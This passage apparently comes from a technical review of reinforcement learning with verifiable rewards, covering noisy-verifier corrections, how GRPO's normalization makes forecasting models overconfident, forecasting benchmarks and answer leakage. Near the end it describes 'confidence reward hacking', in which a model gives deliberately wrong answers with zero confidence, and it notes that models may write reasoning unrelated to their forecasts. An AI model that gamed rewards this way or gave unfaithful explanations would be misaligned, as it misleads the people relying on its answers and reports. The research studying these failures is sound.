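With *f* at 0.1 and *m* at 0.2, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.143. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this a backward correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. It corrects the average reward but does not identify which verdicts were wrong. When *J* is small, it also magnifies the effect of the verifier's random errors. At a *J* of 0.1, an accepted response gets 10 points more than a rejected one.

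A forward correction changes the weight of each response in the update, and it requires only the false-negative rate, *m*. For example, accepted responses could have a weight of +*m* and rejected ones −(1 − *m*). If *m* is 0.2, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then zero for right answers and, if the false-positive rate *f* is 0.1, −0.7 for wrong ones. Only the difference between these two averages affects the average direction of the update, so on average the policy moves in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier.

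Neither correction has any effect if it is applied before GRPO's normalization. Each one replaces the two possible rewards with two other numbers in the same order, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same advantages as before. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after normalization. El Mansouri and colleagues instead change the normalization, either by leaving out the division, as in Dr. GRPO, or by dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect verifier's rewards would have.

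In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, the verifier rejected correct answers written in certain formats, and the forward correction raised the model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were smaller, between 1.2 and 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected responses to a small verifier model.

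El Mansouri and colleagues estimated both error rates in advance from a labeled sample, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Correcting for these errors raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%, their largest gain with a real reward model. On code, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

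These gains may not have come from removing bias. In Dr. GRPO, a correction that uses the same two rates for every question multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*, which adds no information about which answers are right. AdamW, the optimizer that El Mansouri and colleagues used, also largely cancels a constant factor, because it scales each update by the recent size of the gradients. The correction's main remaining effect is to weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Either that or chance differences between runs could explain why, with a *J* of 0.5, the correction took Llama-3.2-1B to 68.5%, above the 65.7% it reached with a perfect verifier.

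El Mansouri and colleagues also ran GRPO with the backward correction applied before normalization, which should leave the advantages essentially unchanged. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with another. The 3.7-point drop is more likely to reflect variation between single runs, though the researchers take these results as confirmation that the correction also needs a new divisor.

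### Errors that are not random

These corrections assume that a verifier is equally likely to err on every question. An incorrect entry in the answer key violates that assumption, because the verifier then rejects the right answer to that question every time.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular mistake 30% of the time and various other mistakes 30% of the time. If the key contains that particular mistake, *m* is 1 and *f* is 0.5, so *J* for this question is −0.5 and training makes the right answer less likely. A correction based on average error rates cannot reverse the direction of the update, because it only multiplies the update by a positive number. If the key instead contained a number that the model never produces, every response would get zero and the question would have no effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes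 the same general point that a label influences training only if the model can generate a response that matches it.

Wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes should therefore be especially harmful. Zhu and Kang (2026) tested this in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. The forward correction did not help, even when it used the true error rates.

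Earlier experiments found less damage from labels that were supposedly all wrong. According to a post from the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) about Zhu and Kang's work, many of those labels were actually right. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the labels were right in one set built from a model's rejected answers. Correct answers had been rejected because some reference answers were incomplete and some checks failed to recognize equivalent answers.

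*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that the damage from wrong labels depended on the model. It replaced correct labels with the most common wrong answer among 96 of the model's own responses. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were corrupted. Llama models tended to earn high rewards during training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers. A verifier decided which answers were wrong, so some of the corrupted labels may have been right.

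Systematic errors can do more harm than random ones if the model can learn to trigger them, because training makes the responses that trigger them more common. The false-positive rate then rises as the policy changes, and *J* can fall from close to 1 to zero or below. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such errors can stall progress or end in collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first, whereas random errors mostly slow learning. They recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training, because a single measurement beforehand would miss the change.

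## Training a model to state probabilities for random outcomes

When the outcome is random, the reward stays noisy even if the verifier makes no mistakes. One remedy is to have the model state a probability and to base the reward on a proper scoring rule. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, GRPO made models extremely overconfident despite this reward, while three similar methods produced well-calibrated models.

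### Forecasts about artificial questions and real genes

The first experiment used artificial data with known probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec generated 10,000 questions, randomly assigned each to one of 20 categories, and gave each category a probability of "yes" drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each question received a single yes-or-no answer, sampled with its category's probability. In place of a language model, they used a table that listed, for each category, the chance of stating each probability from 1% to 99%. The reward was the log score.

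In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, predicted the results of real laboratory work. Biologists had used a form of CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down about 2,000 genes one at a time and measured how the cells changed. Each prompt named one of these genes and described a trait of the cell by listing 15 marker genes. The model stated the chance, from 1% to 99%, that turning down the gene would strongly affect the trait. The test questions were about genes that did not appear in the training questions.

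Bereket and Leskovec trained models with GRPO, with GRPO minus the division by the standard deviation, with RLOO and with PPO.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial questions | Accuracy | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

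On the artificial questions, the model trained with GRPO ended up stating 99% whenever a category's true chance was above one half and 1% whenever it was below. Clipping did not cause this, since the results were nearly the same with one update per batch of responses, where clipping has no effect, and with ten updates and very tight clipping.

### Why accuracy hides the fault

Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. When the true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, even someone who knows them is right only about 75% of the time. All four methods reached that ceiling on the artificial questions. But GRPO produced a calibration error of 0.24, which is the gap between confidence and results for a model that states 99% and is right 75% of the time.

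GRPO's forecasts also lost information about which cases were more likely. When a category with a 60% chance and one with a 95% chance both get a forecast of 99%, the forecasts no longer distinguish them. Bereket and Leskovec measured this by how often a model gave a higher probability to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case, counting ties as half. On the artificial questions, GRPO scored 0.75 and the other methods 0.82. On the genes, GRPO scored 0.69 and the others 0.72. A laboratory deciding which experiments to run first would care about this ranking, which accuracy does not measure.

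### How the division rewards overconfidence

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. Half the responses in a group state 0.7, the other half state 0.9, and the reward is the log score. If the event happens, the reward is −0.105 for 0.9 and −0.357 for 0.7, so the reward for 0.9 is 0.126 above the group's average. If the event does not happen, the reward is −2.303 for 0.9 and −1.204 for 0.7, so the reward for 0.9 is 0.549 below the average.

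| Advantage of the 0.9 forecast | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.126 | −0.549 | −0.077 |
| With division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the model learns to state 0.9 less often, as it should. With it, the model learns to state 0.9 more often.

The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.126 if the event happens and 0.549 if it does not. Dividing by it preserves which forecast scored higher but not by how much, and the 0.9 forecast scores higher than the 0.7 forecast seven times out of ten. A proper scoring rule discourages overconfidence through large but rare penalties, and the division removes the difference in size. The 0.9 forecast therefore has an average advantage of +0.4 over 0.7, and a forecast of 0.99 would have the same advantage.

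### The general formula

The same holds for any mixture of forecasts. Let *p* be the true chance of the event and *q* the probability that a response states. The response receives reward *S*₁ if the event happens and *S*₀ if it does not, and the corresponding average rewards under the current policy are *M*₁ and *M*₀.

1. The true advantage of stating *q* is how far its reward lies above average for each outcome, weighted by the chance of that outcome:

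   *p* × (*S*₁ − *M*₁) + (1 − *p*) × (*S*₀ − *M*₀)

2. In a group of *G* responses, GRPO's average includes the response it is judging, which multiplies the expected advantage by (*G* − 1)/*G*. This constant factor does not change which forecasts training favors.

3. The division then introduces two different spreads, *σ*₁ for groups in which the event happened and *σ*₀ for groups in which it did not:

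   (*p* / *σ*₁) × (*S*₁ − *M*₁) + ((1 − *p*) / *σ*₀) × (*S*₀ − *M*₀)

If the spreads are equal, the division changes only the size of the update. If they differ, the model trains as though the event had another probability:

effective chance = (*p* / *σ*₁) / (*p* / *σ*₁ + (1 − *p*) / *σ*₀)

In the example, this is 0.91 instead of 0.7.

Step 3 is an approximation. Bereket and Leskovec assume that the group is large enough for one response to have little effect on the spread, and they ignore the connection between a group's average and its spread. The formula also leaves out a small constant that GRPO adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The gene experiment used groups of only four, so the formula describes it only roughly. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later proved that the formula with that constant included is exact in the limit of very large groups. The example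 with two forecasts needs no approximation.

### A target that keeps moving

The spreads depend on the model's current forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec simulated an event with a true chance of 0.7 and groups of 1,000 responses. GRPO estimated the forecasts' advantages accurately when the forecasts were spread evenly from 0 to 1. It overestimated the advantages of higher forecasts when the forecasts clustered around 0.7, and overestimated those of extreme forecasts even more when they clustered near 1.

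A short calculation shows why this feeds on itself. Suppose the forecasts cluster tightly around some value *m*. Under the log score, a small increase in a forecast raises its reward in proportion to 1/*m* if the event happens and lowers it in proportion to 1/(1 − *m*) if it does not. The ratio *σ*₀/*σ*₁ is therefore *m*/(1 − *m*), and substituting this into the formula gives a simple rule in terms of odds, meaning a chance divided by one minus that chance:

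effective odds = true odds × odds the model currently states

If an event's true chance is 0.7 and the model forecasts about 0.7, the effective target is 0.84. If the model moves to 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and after the next move it rises to 0.97. The target stays above the forecast until the model reaches the highest probability it can state. For an event with a true chance below one half, the target is always below the forecast. This explains why GRPO pushed every category in the artificial data to 1% or 99%. For a fair coin, the target equals the current forecast, so nothing pulls a wrong forecast back toward 50%.

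The Brier score leads to the same rule, as does any other smooth, strictly proper score. Under such a score, someone who believes the chance is *m* must not expect to gain by slightly changing her forecast, so *m* times the gain if the event happens must equal 1 − *m* times the loss if it does not. This fixes the ratio of the two spreads. Bereket and Leskovec saw the same bias in simulations with the Brier score and expected it for strictly proper scores in general, but left a formal analysis to others.

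### One outcome for the whole group

The two spreads arise because every response in a group is scored against the same recorded outcome. When the likely event happens, all forecasts above one half score fairly well, so their rewards are close together. When it doesn't happen, the rewards are further apart, because the log score penalizes a forecast of 0.9 much more than one of 0.7. The divisor is therefore largest in the groups where overconfident forecasts lose the most.

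If each response were instead scored against its own draw of the outcome, every large group would have about the same mix of the two outcomes. In the example, the divisor would be about 0.77 regardless of any single draw, and the forecast of 0.9 would have an average advantage of −0.10, which has the correct sign. But an experiment or a real event usually provides only one outcome.

Without the division, sharing an outcome reduces noise, because subtracting the group's average removes luck that affects all the forecasts. The advantage of the 0.9 forecast then has a standard deviation of about 0.31, compared with 1.0 if every response had its own draw. PPO does not get this benefit, since its baseline comes from a model that predicts the reward without seeing the outcome. Its updates are therefore noisier, but they point in the right direction on average. In both experiments, models trained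 with PPO were about as well calibrated as those trained with RLOO.

### Larger models and more than two outcomes

The strongest replication comes from Ye and colleagues. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on questions about real events, many with more than two possible answers. They compared training with and without the division under two rewards and scored all 3,188 forecasts from each run. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all possible answers, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

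| Reward used in training | Division | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier score | No | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Log score | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 |
| Log score | No | 0.687 | −1.542 |

The division made the forecasts worse by both measures, whichever one the model trained on. With the log reward, it left the model with a worse Brier score than the 0.731 it had before training. Accuracy did not differ significantly, as in the earlier experiments. The division mainly hurt calibration, and the models stated probabilities that were too extreme.

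Unusable answers account for roughly half of the difference in Brier score between the runs with the Brier reward. The model trained with the division gave 121 such answers, compared with 3 without it, and each received the worst possible score. The runs with the log reward had almost equal numbers of unusable answers, so their gap is cleaner evidence of the division's effect. When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were usable in both runs, the differences in the two scores remained significant.

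With several possible outcomes, dividing by the spread of rewards does not always cause overconfidence. Ye and colleagues show that the effective chance of each outcome is its true chance divided by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the chances sum to one. Suppose three outcomes have true chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If their spreads are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the effective chances are 71%, 21% and 7%. But if the model's forecasts vary most for the most likely outcome, and the spreads are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the effective chances are 33%, 40% and 27%. Training then favors the second outcome over the first, at least until the forecasts change and alter the spreads.

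### Leaving out the division

Removing the division is the simplest fix, and other developers of forecasting models have adopted it. Ye and colleagues note that *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) had already trained without the division. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to state confidence in their own answers, also omits it and cites Bereket and Leskovec as the reason.

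Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, left out the division so that the scoring rule alone would determine what the model gains from each forecast. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with five different proper scores. Its calibration error fell from 0.110 before training to between 0.043, with the log score, and 0.095, with a score that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. These results show that a large model can become well calibrated without the division, but they do not measure the harm it does, because no model was trained with it for comparison.

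### An objection to learning from single outcomes

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, make a broader objection. They trained a model to state, during American football games, each team's chance of winning, and found that rewarding it against the actual result failed. They argue that a single result is a noisy target and that the updates also corrupted the reasoning the model wrote before its forecast.

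Their solution replaces the result with the share of past games that teams in a similar situation went on to win. They also prevent the updates from acting on the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by excluding the reasoning from the training calculation. A 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market.

A reward based on past frequencies also avoids the problem of the two spreads. If similar teams won 70% of the time, a given forecast earns the same reward whether the team wins or loses, so dividing by the spread cannot favor one outcome over the other. But this approach needs many comparable cases. Football has enough games to provide them, though Bereket and Leskovec note that reliable probabilities may not exist in advance for other tasks. Their models became well calibrated when trained on single outcomes, so the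 failure that Singh and colleagues report is not inevitable.

### The case for keeping the division

The main defense of dividing by the standard deviation is about mathematics problems. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that the division works as an adaptive step size. When a model solves a problem about half the time, a small change in the parameters can sharply change its expected reward, so a large step is risky. When the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, the expected reward changes more smoothly and a larger step is safe. The division makes the steps relatively larger in the second case.

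Ge and colleagues prove a better bound on the speed of learning with the division than without it, under several assumptions, including that gradients from different problems do not interfere with one another and that the standard deviation of the rewards averages less than 0.4 over the problems and the training run. In their experiments, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mostly in the middle of training. With a model of 7 billion parameters, they could not distinguish the results with and without it.

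Ge and colleagues' proof also assumes that each question has one fixed correct answer and that the reward is 1 or 0. The rewards for each question then have a single spread under a given policy, and dividing by it changes how much weight the question gets but not which answers training favors. The proof doesn't apply when the outcome is random and the reward scores a stated probability, because each question then has two spreads. Ge and colleagues' findings on mathematics and Bereket and Leskovec's findings on forecasting can therefore both be right.

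Other evidence on tasks with fixed answers is mixed. In *Learning to Correct* (2026), the division helped models learn to solve mazes from fewer attempts. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Removing both the division and a separate adjustment for response length gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO.

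Small differences like these may explain why practical advice has changed little. *What Broke & Why*, a developer guide published in November 2026, recommends starting with plain GRPO and says to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind". That advice is reasonable for mathematics, but on the gene task GRPO's calibration error was about seven times RLOO's.

### What calibrated gene forecasts leave open

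Bereket and Leskovec tested only yes-or-no outcomes and one small language model, a limitation that results from Ye and colleagues partly address. On the gene task, they evaluated all four methods at the same late point in training, which was the best point for only three of them. The fourth, GRPO, had begun to score worse on the validation questions early on, so a developer who watched that score and stopped in time would have gotten a less overconfident model than the one they evaluated.

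The second is the choice of examples. Strong effects are rare in the laboratory data, but half of the examples in the task had one, and the other half were those that most clearly appeared to have none. A model calibrated on such a set would overestimate the chance of a strong effect in ordinary use. If only 5% of cases had a strong effect, and nothing else about the examples changed, a forecast of 80% would correspond to a real chance of about 17%.

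A Stanford student project, *Calibrated Reinforcement Learning for LLM-Guided Perturbation Screen Design* (Thieme, 2026), gives some evidence from less balanced data. Thieme trained Qwen3-8B without the division on similar gene experiments, using a reward that combined correctness with the Brier score. The model's calibration error was 0.071 on a cell type held out of training, where 32% of cases had an effect. Thieme did not train a version with the division for comparison.

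It is also unclear how much of the uncertainty in the gene task is irreducible. Each combination of gene and trait has one recorded result, and a forecast of 60% may reflect gaps in Qwen3-4B's knowledge of biology more than randomness in the experiment. GRPO's bias is the same whichever is the source of the uncertainty, because the reward depends only on the stated probability and the result. But only the artificial questions show that the other methods can recover probabilities known to be correct.

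Calibrated forecasts also don't show that a model reasoned well about uncertainty. The reward scores the final number, so a model could learn how often certain kinds of genes matter, use that to forecast well, and write an explanation unrelated to its forecast. Bereket and Leskovec warn about this in their own models. *PertMind* (2026), which also trains Qwen3-4B on gene experiments, adds that a model's reasoning may be unfaithful even when published research supports its biological claims.

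### A bias that more data does not cure

People who overreact to random variation mostly make errors that cancel out. A driver who revises her estimate too much after each trip is still about right on average, but smaller revisions would bring her estimates closer to the truth.

GRPO's overconfidence is a different kind of error. For the earlier event with a true chance of 0.7, the table shows how often the advantages, added up over several outcomes, favor stating 0.9 over stating 0.7. Half of each group is assumed to state 0.9 and the other half 0.7 for every outcome.

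| Outcomes | Favor 0.9 without division | Favor 0.9 with division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 15% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.5% | more than 99.9% |

A single outcome favors the overconfident forecast 70% of the time, whether or not the program divides by the group's standard deviation. Training on more outcomes corrects this mistake without the division but reinforces it otherwise. When the program does divide, larger groups do not remove the bias, and smaller training steps only delay the overconfidence.

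The closest human equivalent would be someone who judges two forecasters by how often each one beats the other and ignores by how much. She would prefer the forecaster who always says 0.9, and a longer record would only make her more certain.

Adjusting to the spread of outcomes can help, as it did for people in Diederen and Schultz's experiment. A bar showed them the spread in advance, so their adjustment could not depend on how the next reward turned out. GRPO measures the spread after the outcome, so its adjustment depends on that outcome.

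A training program could also set its divisor in advance, because the scoring rule determines each forecast's score under either result. In the example, the two spreads average 0.34. Dividing by 0.34 under either result would give the 0.9 forecast an average advantage of −0.23, so training would no longer reward overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec tested only the simpler fix of removing the division.

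## Training on real events that happen only once

Bereket and Leskovec could check forecasts on their artificial questions against known probabilities. That is impossible for an election or a central bank's decision, because it happens only once and we can't tell from the result how likely that result was. Developers can still train models on such events by combining many different questions, but they also need many questions to find out whether the training worked.

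### Pooling questions that each resolve once

If an event has a true chance *p* and the model states *q*, then

expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term comes from irreducible uncertainty and the second from the model's error. One outcome is not enough to separate the two, but many outcomes can reveal an error that the model repeats.

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a company will meet its announced launch date, but companies meet these dates only 60% of the time. Forecasting 80% gives an average Brier score of 0.28, while forecasting 60% gives 0.24, which is better because lower scores are more accurate. On a single launch, the 80% forecast scores better 60% of the time, but over 100 independent launches it has the better total less than 2% of the time. The outcomes can therefore show that the model gives announcements too much weight, even though they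 don't reveal the true chance for any particular launch.

Training on events that happen only once works only if the questions have something in common. A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update after a delayed product launch can also change its forecasts about delays in bridge construction. If an outcome depended on a fact unrelated to anything else, the model would learn nothing from it that helped with later questions.

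Pooling also reveals little about individual events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate. The model needs evidence that distinguishes launches with a 50% chance from launches with a 70% chance.

Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's avoidable error into two gaps. The information gap is the loss from missing relevant evidence that was available. The reporting gap is the loss from stating a probability that the evidence it found does not support. They prove that maximizing a strictly proper score minimizes the sum of the two gaps if no answers leak to the model.

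The quality of the questions matters as well as their number. In *Curating the Future*, training on questions generated from daily news made Qwen3 models worse at forecasting, and it helped only after the researchers carefully selected the questions.

### A small model against o1 and the betting market

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and four co-authors trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet money on events. For each question, they chose a random date while betting was open and showed the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score, and unusable answers got the worst possible reward.

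The team showed the model each question once, in chronological order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes themselves. To avoid the overconfidence that GRPO's division causes, they tried GRPO without it and also ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline. Standard GRPO put 39.3% of forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. However, the model trained without the division sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. In a longer run that added about 100,000 computer-generated questions, the team penalized foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations. These problems became less common but did not disappear.

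The test used 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without division, longer run | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, longer run, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

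A small trained model forecast at least as well as o1, a leading reasoning model of the time, and was better calibrated. The advantage over o1 was statistically significant for ReMax but not for GRPO without division. Both still did much worse than the market. ReMax had scored 0.199 with only the original 10,000 questions. The team then added data and combined forecasts at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change helped.

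The team also simulated a one-share bet on every question, buying whichever side was priced below the model's forecast. The ReMax bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, compared with a profit of $39 for o1. A forecaster can have a worse Brier score than the market and still make money, because the bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price. Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. On questions priced close to 0% or 100%, the bets did no better than chance.

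### Stronger forecasters in 2026

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions that a separate system had already researched. On a Metaculus tournament, where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. Without Mantic's research and tools, training added only 3 points. A forecaster who knew only that 18.8% of questions in the previous tournament had resolved "yes", and gave every question that probability, would have scored 22.3, about half the trained model's score.

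In their 2026 comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues improved the same model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165 on 965 questions. About 28.5% of the events in those questions happened, so predicting 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to find its own evidence by searching dated news articles, and to forecast each event at several points before it resolved. After training, the outcome it rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Its Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.771. The researchers also tested the original and trained models on evidence gathered by each, and found that training had improved both the searches and the stated probabilities.

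*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained 35-billion-parameter model beat every frontier model tested. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). However, every model in the comparison did worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.250, and the market scored 0.189. The better evidence for training is the comparison with the untrained model, which failed to answer about a fifth of the questions and had a calibration error of 0.185, compared with 0.128 after training.

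The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on standard questions. In the Metaculus contests, a team of professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead has since shrunk to 0.26 points, which is not statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

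The ForecastBench result is open to dispute. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The benchmark also gives forecasters the market price on some questions. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of 527 entrants beat that price.

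It is also unclear how much of this parity came from reinforcement learning on forecasts. The leading ForecastBench system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with a careful search process, and Mantic did well in tournaments before it trained its own model. *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), from Turtel's company Lightning Rod Labs, reports that the company's small model scored 67.7 against the superforecasters' 69.3, but it does not explain how the company trained the model.

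### How many questions it takes to compare two forecasters

If two forecasters state *a* and *b* and the outcome is *y*, the difference between their Brier scores is

(*a* − *y*)² − (*b* − *y*)² = (*a* − *b*) × (*a* + *b* − 2*y*)

When their forecasts are 20 points apart and the event has even odds, this difference has a standard deviation of 0.2. The 2025 experiment implies a similar figure, because a gap of 0.011 over 1,265 questions between ReMax and o1 was only just significant.

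To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about

number of questions = (2.8 × standard deviation / gap)²

| True gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 130 |
| 0.02 | 780 |
| 0.01 | 3,100 |
| 0.005 | 13,000 |
| 0.002 | 78,000 |

These numbers apply when both forecasters answer the same questions, which cancels much of the luck. If they answered different questions, detecting a gap of 0.01 would take about 8,000 questions each.

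By this estimate, Afifi and colleagues would need about 300 times as many questions to establish a lead of 0.002 over Claude Opus 4.5. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* reports large gains from training DeepSeek V3.1, but its test had 100 questions, too few to reliably detect gaps smaller than about 0.056.

Related events provide less information than independent ones. If questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, then 3,100 questions provide about as much information as 1,100 independent ones. Repeated forecasts of one event overlap even more. Because the 3,188 forecasts in their tests concern only 230 events, Ye and colleagues calculate margins of error by resampling whole events.

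A small set of related outcomes, such as the races in one election, provides limited evidence of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for the market across 16 races. Alaska was still undecided, and the other result there would have changed the scores to 0.108 and 0.130. One race could therefore change the superforecasters' score by more than their lead over the market. The races also shared a national mood and similar polls, so someone who leaned toward the party that did well would have looked skilled in many of them at once.

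Luck can affect all the questions in a test period at once. A model that expects little to change will do well in a quiet spring and badly in a crisis. Testing it on thousands of questions from that spring would give a narrow margin of error but wouldn't show how badly it does in a crisis, so a convincing test needs several separate periods.

### Questions about the past can leak their answers

Developers usually train on past events because waiting for new ones would delay each reward by weeks. The model must then forecast without access to anything published after the forecast date. Later information can still leak in, because the model's original training data may contain the outcome or a web page may have changed since its stated date. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2030 and has already resolved, the answer is almost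 certainly yes. Turtel et al. (2025) therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also used OpenAI's o3 to find headlines that revealed later events.

A small leak can change a model's score as much as a real improvement. If a model with a Brier score of 0.20 learns the answers to 5% of the questions, its score falls by 0.01 to 0.19, and that drop is about the size of ReMax's advantage over o1. Leaks during training could be more harmful, because the model would be trained to look for them.

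Strict filters can also remove information the model needs. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, remove results with late dates, and have another model check what is left. In one example, their trained model had to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. After the filters rejected two pages, the model reasoned about what Trump might do "if elected 2024". It forecast 20%, and no meeting took place, so it received an excellent Brier score of 0.04, the same score a well-informed forecast of 20% would have received.

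*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaked outcomes by training on events that have not happened yet. Its system generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and assigns rewards once the events resolve.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages confident guessing

In a forecasting question, the model only has to state a probability. RLVR more often requires the model to choose an answer, with a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A guess with a 20% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.2, while "I don't know" gets 0. The reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model sounds, so training doesn't discourage false certainty.

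Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence after answering and add a Brier term:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, stating *p* as the confidence gives an average reward of *p*².

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong reward | With Brier term, honest confidence | With Brier term, claimed certainty |
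|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model scores best by giving its most likely answer and stating the true probability that the answer is right. A guess still scores slightly higher on average than no answer, but claiming certainty about a guess greatly lowers the expected score.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. Under the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score of 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right averages −0.24. The log score has this problem even when combined with the reward for correctness, because the wrong answer still scores 0 and the honest one averages −0.07. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this use of deliberately wrong answers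 "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can arise on practical datasets.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
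|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

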